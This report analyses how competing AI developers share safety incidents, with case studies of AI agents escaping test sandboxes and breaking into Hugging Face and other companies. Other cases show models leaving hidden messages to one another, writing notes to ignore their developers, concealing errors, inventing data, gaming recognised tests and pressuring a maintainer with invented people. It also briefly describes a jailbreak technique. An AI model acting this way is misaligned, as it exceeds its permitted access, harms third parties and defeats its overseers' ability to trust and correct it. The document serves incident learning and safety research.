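# Sharing safety incidents and dangerous findings among competing AI developers

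## What would have to pass from one AI developer to another, and how could it travel?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train large general-purpose AI models. They compete with one another and test their models largely in private. In testing or daily use, a developer sometimes sees a model do something alarming, such as break out of a test environment, deceive its users or give real help with a weapon. Rivals build their models in much the same way, so their models may have the same flaw without their knowing it. Sharing safety incidents and dangerous findings means telling rivals about them through publication, private contact or an intermediary organization.

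For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most to protect AI systems. Better sharing of information and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI.

### Why one developer's flaw may be another's

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, where 71 models each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.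 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that this is due to overlapping training text from the internet, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and a common underlying architecture. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will fail independently, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

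A 2025 experiment by Anthropic bears more directly on safety than wrong answers in a quiz do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's text about it. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated offices where only harmful conduct would serve their goals. Models from every major developer in the test sometimes chose such conduct, including blackmail and corporate espionage, and Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach".

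Other results differ widely between models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on hacking tasks and counted 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of the tests, according to Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026). One Anthropic model accounted for 17 of them, an OpenAI model for two, and the other five models for none. An alarming observation at one developer gives its rivals good reason to check their own models, but does not prove that they have the same problem.

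Sometimes the problem that developers share lies in their working practices rather than their models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched its own test records and found that its models had also entered outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection left open by mistake. But both companies had run capable models, with some safeguards off, in environments that they wrongly believed were sealed. Anthropic's faulty environment came from an outside supplier, Irregular. Gekker and colleagues describe Irregular as serving AI developers and governments in general, so an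 error by such a supplier can expose several competitors at once.

### What there is to share

The knowledge worth passing on falls into six kinds, and different people can use each.

| Kind | What it is | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incident | An AI system did harm or exceeded its authority, in testing, internal use or public use | Security and testing teams, who can search their own logs for the same thing |
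| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard | The same teams, before the harm happens to them |
| Dangerous capability | A test result showing that a model can, for example, help to make a biological weapon | Teams that design tests and safeguards; governments preparing defences |
| Dangerous tendency | A leaning towards deception, sabotage or evasion of oversight | Training and alignment researchers; anyone who uses one model to supervise another |
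| Attack on safeguards | A "jailbreak" or other method of getting round a model's refusals | Safeguard teams wherever the same attack works |
| Failed remedy | A fix that a developer tried and that fell short | Researchers about to try the same fix |

The last four are dangerous findings, which reveal a hazard that has not yet caused an incident. Some are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends releasing only overall results, broad categories of attack and cleaned-up examples. According to the paper, the greatest risk comes from attacks that work on many models, or on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and no one can patch centrally. But attacks that work on many models are also the ones that rivals most need to know about in full.

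Outsiders can hardly see a developer's failed remedies, although they can test its released models for bad tendencies. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research ran such tests and found covert actions in models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as well as in OpenAI's own. Training against this behaviour reduced it substantially without eliminating it. Other developers know about that partial failure because OpenAI and Apollo published it. If OpenAI had quietly dropped the method, rivals could not have learned why by testing its released models.

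### The chain a warning must pass along

Safety researchers in older industries treat learning from accidents as a series of steps. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association for safety and reliability, lists reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and checking that it worked. Obstacles can arise at any step, and learning fails if any step is not completed. The series is longer between competitors. Someone at the first developer must notice the problem, record it and recognise that it matters. Managers and lawyers must clear the warning before someone sends it. The right team at the rival must then receive it, believe it and act on it.

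In a hypothetical case, Developer A has trained a model that behaves well when a prompt is worded like a typical safety test and cuts corners when it is not, so its test scores overstate how well it behaves. Developer B buys test questions from the same supplier, so its next model will probably behave the same way.

Staff at A may not notice, since good scores give them no reason to suspect a problem. Even a company that knows what it is looking for can miss it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts but overlooked another set, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for an outside reviewer.

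Suppose an engineer at A does notice. She might reword the test, mention it in a chat and write no report, or write two lines that nobody outside her team can understand. In *Increasing the Learning Potential from Events* (Drupsteen, Bos and colleagues, 2013), staff at two Dutch industrial sites complained that incident reports were too brief, full of abbreviations and short of context.

Her report then has to be noticed among thousands of others. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios article, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, most of them without known harm. It is hard to pick out the few that matter. Before the Hugging Face breach, some staff at OpenAI had seen agents leaving one another messages in an unexpected place, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for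 incident response did not recognise the significance of this.

If A's managers do understand the point, its lawyers may still read the report as an admission that A published misleading safety scores for a product already on sale. ESReDA lists the conflict between learning and fear of liability as an underlying cause of failure to learn. Company policy may also give the engineer little support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework as vague because it says only that the company "may" engage outsiders and will "aim to" share information with authorities.

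Even if the lawyers agree to share the finding, A might leave out the wording that allowed the model to recognise the test, because A regards it as a trade secret. B would then learn only that some models can recognise some tests, which it already knew. Or the full version might reach B's security staff, who deal with stolen passwords, but never the people who build B's tests. Similarly, management at one of the Dutch sites emailed safety information to operators who had no time to read it and, in some cases, no computer.

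B's researchers may also doubt the warning, since A could be boasting about a model clever enough to spot a test, or hoping to delay B's next release. Outsiders have already suspected developers of boasting in real disclosures. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London as saying that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

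And B may believe all of it and still do nothing, because its release is two weeks away. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. In one case that Drupsteen and colleagues studied, a crew repaired the wrong pipe. The company had already worked out a solution after a similar mistake but had not yet put it in place.

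Simple arithmetic shows how small losses add up. If each of the eight links holds with probability 0.9, an illustrative figure and not a measured one, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

If each of the eight links works 80% of the time, about 17% of warnings get through. For 90% to get through, each link would have to work almost 99% of the time. A single weak link can also stop most warnings. If legal clearance works 30% of the time and the other seven links work 90% of the time, about 14% get through.

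The multiplication is exact if 0.9 is the chance that a link holds once all the earlier ones have held. If 0.9 is each link's average success rate, the links must also be independent. They aren't, because a break-in at another company, for example, is easy to notice, hard to leave out of the records and obviously important, so those links tend to hold together. With an average of 0.9 at each link, the chance that every link holds could be anywhere from 0.2, if no two links ever fail in the same case, to 0.9, if they always fail together.

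Suppose that half of all findings are spectacular and pass each link with probability 0.99, while the other half are dull and pass with probability 0.81. The average per link is still 0.9, and the share of all findings that arrive rises to 55%. But 92% of the spectacular findings arrive, compared with only 19% of the dull ones. The dull findings include many near misses and A's test-reading model.

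### The routes

A developer can send the same warning by more than one route, but extra routes help only with the links after clearance. If each of the eight links has a 0.9 chance of holding, a second independent route for the last four raises the overall chance of success from 0.43 to 0.58. More routes could not raise it above 0.66, the chance that the first four links hold. The seven main routes compare roughly as follows.

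| Route | Speed | Detail | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Days to months | Medium; authors leave out what would help attackers or expose victims | Everyone, attackers included |
| Direct contact | Hours to days | High | One company at a time |
| Industry body | Days to weeks, once members have agreed terms | High, within the agreed subjects | Members |
| Steward | Weeks to months | Medium; anonymity costs context | Potentially the whole industry |
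| Government | Fast on the way in, uncertain on the way out | High on the way in, lower on the way out | Potentially every developer in the country |
| Outside tester | Weeks to months | High for the company tested, low for others | Its clients, and readers of its public reports |
| Staff who talk or move | Unpredictable | High, including know-how that no document holds | Whoever they talk to or join |

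Public release can prompt other developers to act quickly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and its own post asked other developers to carry out similar reviews. But Anthropic withheld most transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had entered. Direct contact lets developers share more detail. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared the stolen credentials each had found and saw within a day that they were probably investigating the same event. Hugging Face was the victim, however, so it had a strong reason to share information.

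An industry body suits material that several companies need but that is too sensitive to publish. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023. Its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

A steward is a body that collects, anonymises and redistributes developers' reports without competing with the developers or punishing them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers should lead this work. It says developers have detailed records of their own failures but can't see failures across the industry, and it offers aviation's reporting schemes as models. It calls anonymising the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be too optimistic, because the industry has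 so few leading companies that the subject of a report can reveal who sent it.

An outside tester can have access to several competitors at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and could withdraw without public mention before approving any of it for release. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between them. A tester in that position may know that two rivals share a weakness but not be free to tell either about the other.

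Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that documents leave out. ESReDA stresses tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can hardly put into words, and quotes the safety writer Trevor Kletz's remark that only people have memory "and they move on". A rival that hires them gains this knowledge, but nobody can plan a warning system around job changes, and confidentiality agreements limit what former staff may say.

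### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that proposals for better warning often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has happened, and a law or order usually requires it. Incident response is containing an event and recovering from it, often in real time and mostly by the affected developer's own staff.

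In the invented case, A responds by withdrawing the inflated scores and retesting its model, and shares by telling B. It may never have to report anything, because no one has been harmed and a law that defines incidents by their damage would not cover a model that reads its tests. The Frontier Model Forum expects near misses and early signs in general to fall below reporting thresholds, and considers voluntary channels better suited to them.

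Confusing the three causes problems, according to the brief. If telling a rival about a problem triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will tell rivals less. Very broad reporting duties can make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and deadlines that assume a finished investigation produce unreliable reports. A duty to report also doesn't give the authority the staff to act on the reports. The FMF prefers narrow duties, which suit its members because they are the companies that would have to do the reporting. But a narrow duty leaves more of the early signs to voluntary channels, where a company can choose to stay silent.

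## What did rivals learn from one another's AI incidents in 2025 and 2026?

The best test so far of whether one AI developer's warnings reach the others came in July 2026. During an internal evaluation of hacking skills, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI published a notice on 21 July, and by the end of the month Anthropic, Meta and Google had all learned that their own models had also broken into real systems.

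### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had seen earlier signs, which its technical report traces back to 8 May. That day, an agent in training was given a task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried to get round the restrictions. Within days, agents were leaving one another requests in a shared store of software packages. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity, and also saw that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the store in the same way, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and restarted hacking tests the day after that.

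Agents then found another flaw in the same software and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

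Rivals knew within about a day of OpenAI understanding what had happened, but eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Nearly all of that delay came before OpenAI had linked its agents to a victim. OpenAI's message to JFrog on 6 July shows that it could pass on a warning quickly when it saw an ordinary software flaw, which JFrog could then fix for its other customers. But nobody at a rival developer learned from that message that agents might pool what they found and escape a test together.

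In its account of its initial response, OpenAI says it dealt with several parties, including Hugging Face, JFrog, other affected companies and outside investigators, and mentions no private warning to another developer. OpenAI may still have sent one, since members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange information privately. But Anthropic says its own search began after OpenAI's public disclosure, and it mentions no earlier notice.

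The first notice, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), also lacked detail. Published on 21 July, it explained that models had exploited an unknown flaw to get online and had sought the test's solutions. It left out the name of the software, the signs from May and June, and the messages between agents. An update on 28 July named the software and disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. Security teams could act on the first notice, but researchers studying how agents cooperate had to wait until August, when the agents' messages became public.

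### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day after staff saw transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three break-ins. On 27 July it told its testing supplier, Irregular, and tried to contact the three organisations affected. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

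Without a warning, Anthropic would probably have gone on missing them. The three break-ins took up six test runs out of 141,006. Until then the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, as it admits in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1,000 runs would have contained at least one of the six with a probability of only

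1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04.

OpenAI's notice prompted Anthropic to search everything for similar cases, in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. A warning with few details can therefore prompt a search but also limit what people look for.

A wider review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in Irregular's tests, including the fourth, which the July search had missed. In its July post, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure because its models had wrongly believed they were inside a simulation. But the model in the fourth case never reasoned that it was in a simulation, SecurityWeek reports. It treated the systems it was attacking as part of the approved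 exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an uninvolved party in only 1%.

By 31 August Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. It now blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A rival that read only the July post might have sealed its test environments without changing how it trained its models. Developers that act on early warnings also need the later corrections, because the first explanation may change.

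Anthropic also used the details OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face breach, and thanked OpenAI for making them public. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the breach. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. Anthropic concluded that a lot of cheating during training can make a model willing to carry out long series of harmful actions. Other developers can check this causal finding against their own training. Anthropic could hardly have designed the simulations so closely around the breach if OpenAI had announced only that it had occurred.

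A public warning can prompt rivals to search for similar incidents, and a detailed one can inform research. It is unknown whether a private warning would have done the same. A private warning could have named the software and described the agents' messages on the first day, but it would have put less pressure on Anthropic, which after 21 July had to expect customers, reporters and officials to ask whether Claude had done anything similar.

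### One supplier and four developers

The other developers mostly did not find their incidents by searching. Their supplier told them.

| Whose models | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | Its own alerts and investigation, 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
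| Meta, in Irregular's tests | Irregular, late July | 6 August |
| Google, in Irregular's tests | Irregular, late July | 18 September |

In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July about a break-in by an OpenAI model that OpenAI had not known about. A made-up company in one of Irregular's exercises happened to share its name with a real website, the test machines were online by mistake, and the model had broken into the real site. Irregular also mentioned related incidents at other developers. OpenAI's public notice, eight days before Irregular contacted it, had prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic had then told Irregular.

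Meta announced its case on 6 August, blaming a mistake by Irregular and describing its model's conduct as similar to what other companies had reported, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

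For seven weeks, the public saw what looked like a series of separate escapes. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that most of it was one problem at one supplier, so the lesson is more about managing suppliers than about what models can do. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also traces the disclosures to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario and the common factor was unintended internet access. ComplexDiscovery compares cases at four developers from a period of less than three weeks and warns against treating them as one repeated failure. In one of those cases, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI fetched test answers from a public site because the list of permitted sites was too broad.

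Irregular knew more about the pattern than any of its customers, but out of respect for their processes it waited until they had commented publicly before giving its own account, which named none of them. By 30 July, a developer that did not use Irregular could have learned to check whether its test machines were online, but not that models from four companies had gone astray in the same supplier's tests. Knowing that would have given it a much better reason to suspect a problem of its own.

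The private route worked quickly here. But Irregular was telling each customer about that customer's own model and had a strong commercial reason to do so, whereas a developer gets no such benefit from warning a competitor.

### The UK institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also running hacking tests in July, with internet access deliberately left on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed strange data leaving a test machine and shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do. AISI told OpenAI about an OpenAI model's part in the incident on 3 August and published its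 report the next day, having already alerted GitHub, the site where most of this took place.

In this case, a government body was the first to know, and it told developers and the public within a week. It could do so partly because it had no product to protect, though it had to admit its own mistakes.

The clean record of five of the seven models should not reassure their makers, because each model had so few runs. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, 43 of them with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about nine runs for each of the others. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. A model equally prone to misbehave would have about a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without incident, since (34/43)⁹ ≈ 0.12. For a model as prone as GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, the chance would be about 77%. These calculations assume that the runs were independent.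 They were not entirely independent, because some agents picked up accounts and files that others had left behind, and an OpenAI agent reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

Other testers could use AISI's report immediately. One of its lessons concerns tasks that an agent cannot solve within the rules, or believes it cannot. AISI had set some of these tasks by mistake. OpenAI's agents had started probing for a way out in May after receiving a task they could not complete. OpenAI had this evidence in its logs more than two months before AISI's test, but did not yet understand it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable, and to write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of as descriptions of the environment.

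In August, AISI could not say when the agent had identified its targets as real. Rivals would most want to know this because it affects whether labelling tests more clearly would help. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) gave a partial answer, reporting that the model attacked just as often when researchers replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Rivals had received the warning within a week, but they waited more than two months for evidence about the cause.

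### Testing each other's models in 2025

Before these incidents, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Tech Edition reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini performed much like Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic thought GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 carried a greater risk of misuse.

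The exercise shows that two close competitors can agree on terms for examining each other's products and then publish unflattering results. It also let each company have its models examined by people who had built different tests and had no stake in the models passing. The finding that o3 and o4-mini resembled Anthropic's models gave other developers some reason to suspect that their own models might have the same tendencies. But Anthropic risked little by pointing out weaknesses in GPT-4o. It is harder for a company to tell rivals about a weakness it has found in its own model when no outsider has asked about it.

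### OpenAI's incident reports and deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports about its own models and a procedure for issuing more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises them. A model related to Astra, then unreleased, wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 notes containing such instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed mistakes and invented missing data during training. Another model searched for leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In the other three cases, models posted files on public sites without asking, passed messages between training runs that should have been separate, and shared a workbook online despite orders to use only local files.

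Most of these are dangerous tendencies or near misses, which companies have the least reason to announce. Researchers who train models at other companies can look for the same behaviors in their own logs. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard for disclosure.

Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer and will generally concern complex cases involving other companies, such as the Hugging Face breach. Security concerns, legal duties and the time others need to fix a flaw can delay the details, but OpenAI may publish a short notice first.

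If the team that saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet had flagged the matter on 26 May, and OpenAI had put it on the 12-day track, rivals could have read about it by 11 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the deadlines do not help anyone recognise that such messages are worth flagging. One of the six reports covers an upload from October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If both dates are right, OpenAI noticed the upload more than four months after it happened, a delay that makes a promise to publish within six days much less useful.

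### What a pause tells a competitor

Rivals can also learn from a developer's decision to stop work. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed a two-week halt on some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the AI newsletter thezvi. A larger training run stayed on hold. Competitors could see that OpenAI was worried enough to delay work on its next models, but Altman's remark gave researchers nothing to test for. The report on the Astra-related model, published in mid-September, did give them something to test for.

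Anthropic also stopped some work after its incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers both companies' decisions, but Anthropic linked its pauses to its own incidents. It had already announced in July that it had stopped its hacking tests. It disclosed a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning only in its 31 August post, after most of that work had resumed. So there is no sign that either company stopped because the other had.

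The same post also describes earlier incidents that competitors might have wanted to know about sooner. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to score better on honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, and found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Other developers could have made the same mistake, and if the August post was their first notice, it reached them four to six months after the incidents.

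OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that training of its leading models now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Competitors can copy these measures, which makes them more useful than the news of the pause.

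### The warnings that never travelled

All of these cases became public, so they are weak evidence of how often developers keep incidents to themselves. One that nearly stayed hidden came out in September, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI's agents had been writing there. The company admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency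 laws passed so far would not cover such events. OpenAI released its six incident reports 12 days after the researchers published their findings.

In most of the known cases, someone outside the company already knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI knew of any connection. Irregular knew about all four of its customers' cases, reporters learned of Google's case before Google spoke about it publicly, and the wiki was public. Publicity also carried legal risk. Within three weeks of OpenAI's first notice, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told the company that it might have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

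A problem that stays inside one company leaves no public evidence. For example, outsiders had no way to see the messages that OpenAI's agents left in the company's own software store in May.

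## What do the AI industry's own bodies let competitors share?

When OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in May 2026, the company already had a private channel to five of its competitors. In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), signed an agreement that lets them exchange safety information without publishing it. The agreement suits some kinds of warning much better than others, and outsiders can see very little of how the companies use it.

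### The March 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. They opened membership to companies that build and deploy "frontier" models, roughly the most capable ones, and that show a strong commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, after showing the FMF that they had a record of building safeguards into their models. Two years later, the FMF still listed the same six members.

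The companies took 20 months to get from the promise to a signed agreement. For about a year, staff at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) worked with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a more modest effort during this time. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on hostile users, the FMF made sure that the relevant researchers at other member companies knew. The material was already public, but the alerts helped get it to the right teams, which warnings often fail to reach.

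A common agreement also saves a lot of negotiation. Without one, six companies that wanted to exchange information privately with each other would need 15 two-way contracts (6 × 5 / 2).

The agreement covers three categories of information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes them in the same words as the original announcement did:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. The examples are jailbreaks, other inputs designed to mislead a model, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
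- Threats, meaning attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm to society. Examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and "model autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own.

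### Following one jailbreak through the rules

Suppose Developer A, an FMF member, finds that its model refuses to help a user grow a dangerous virus but helps if the user hides the request in a long spreadsheet of laboratory supplies. This is a jailbreak, and it concerns biological weapons, so A may send it to the other five members, though nothing published suggests that A has to.

A may not use the agreement to warn anyone else. The FMF said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other leading developers, but in May it still described the exchange as a pilot among members. It was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

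Developer B, another member, may use what it receives only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief. For A's jailbreak, those purposes would allow B to do the following.

| Permitted use | What B could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people who try the trick |
| Safe development of models | Write artificial examples of it and train the model to refuse them |
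| Incident response | Decide in advance what to do if a user succeeds |
| Model evaluations | Add the trick to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Adapt its filters to check the contents of spreadsheets |
| Safety research | Study why hiding a request works |
| Safety guidance development | Change its internal rules for releasing models |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Set an alert for similar requests |
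| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same gap in its own systems and close it |

B's sales staff would not be allowed to use the jailbreak to win over A's customers, and its engineers would not be allowed to use it to build a better commercial biology model. Many cases would be less clear. If B learns to block the jailbreak without refusing ordinary laboratory questions, its model becomes both safer and more attractive to paying laboratories. The FMF's public summary gives no rule for such mixed benefits. It also leaves open whether B may show the jailbreak to an outside company that writes its safety tests. If not, members that buy their tests from a supplier such as Irregular would find it hard to use the warning.

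### Findings that fit badly

The FMF has not published any rulings on difficult cases, but its wording gives a fair idea of where they would fall.

| Finding | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past a filter against weapons advice | Vulnerabilities | Plain |
| Someone tries to steal a model | Threats | Plain |
| A model breaks into real companies' systems | Capabilities of concern | Plain |
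| A model deceives its testers | Weaknesses, or capabilities of concern | Arguable |
| Agents in training get round their restrictions, without harm so far | Capabilities of concern | Arguable |
| A training method fails to stop deception | Weaknesses, at a stretch | Left to the member's discretion |
| A supplier leaves test machines online by mistake | None | Left to the member's discretion |

All the FMF's examples of weaknesses involve an outsider doing something to a model. A tendency to deceive testers is certainly a weakness in the ordinary sense, but it may need no attacker. The "model autonomy" category is a closer fit, but it covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and a model lying about having checked its work falls far short of that. A model that hid its hacking skills during a test would fit better, because hacking is one of the dangers the agreement names.

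A Frontier Model Forum (FMF) brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses, but none of the FMF's three categories for sharing mentions them. The categories describe subjects rather than events, so a member that wants to share a near miss has to argue that it reveals a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability.

OpenAI's staff would have struggled to make that argument about the agents' messages in May 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly counted as a capability of concern, but OpenAI understood it so late that a private message could have reached rivals only a day before the public notice.

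If attackers get past a filter, members can share the method as a vulnerability. It is less clear whether they can share a finding that a remedy falls short, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found with their training against covert behaviour. The brief requires only that information "relate to" one of the categories. Members seem to read this broadly, since the FMF includes improved safety protocols among the things they have exchanged, but a member that would rather keep its failures private can read it narrowly.

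The most useful advice in July was to check whether supposedly isolated test machines were connected to the internet. This advice fits the agreement least well because it does not describe an attacker, a capability or a flaw in a model.

### The first year

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, is the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) main account of its results. The FMF reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories and used it to improve the safety and security of their models. The FMF had also used the exchange to produce guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that both a researcher and an attacker might ask. It planned to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish with members and others.

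The members have also agreed on a scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards against hacking. Amazon contributed to this work, according to a Frontier Model Forum statement. A shared scale could help a rival's staff decide which warnings to read first.

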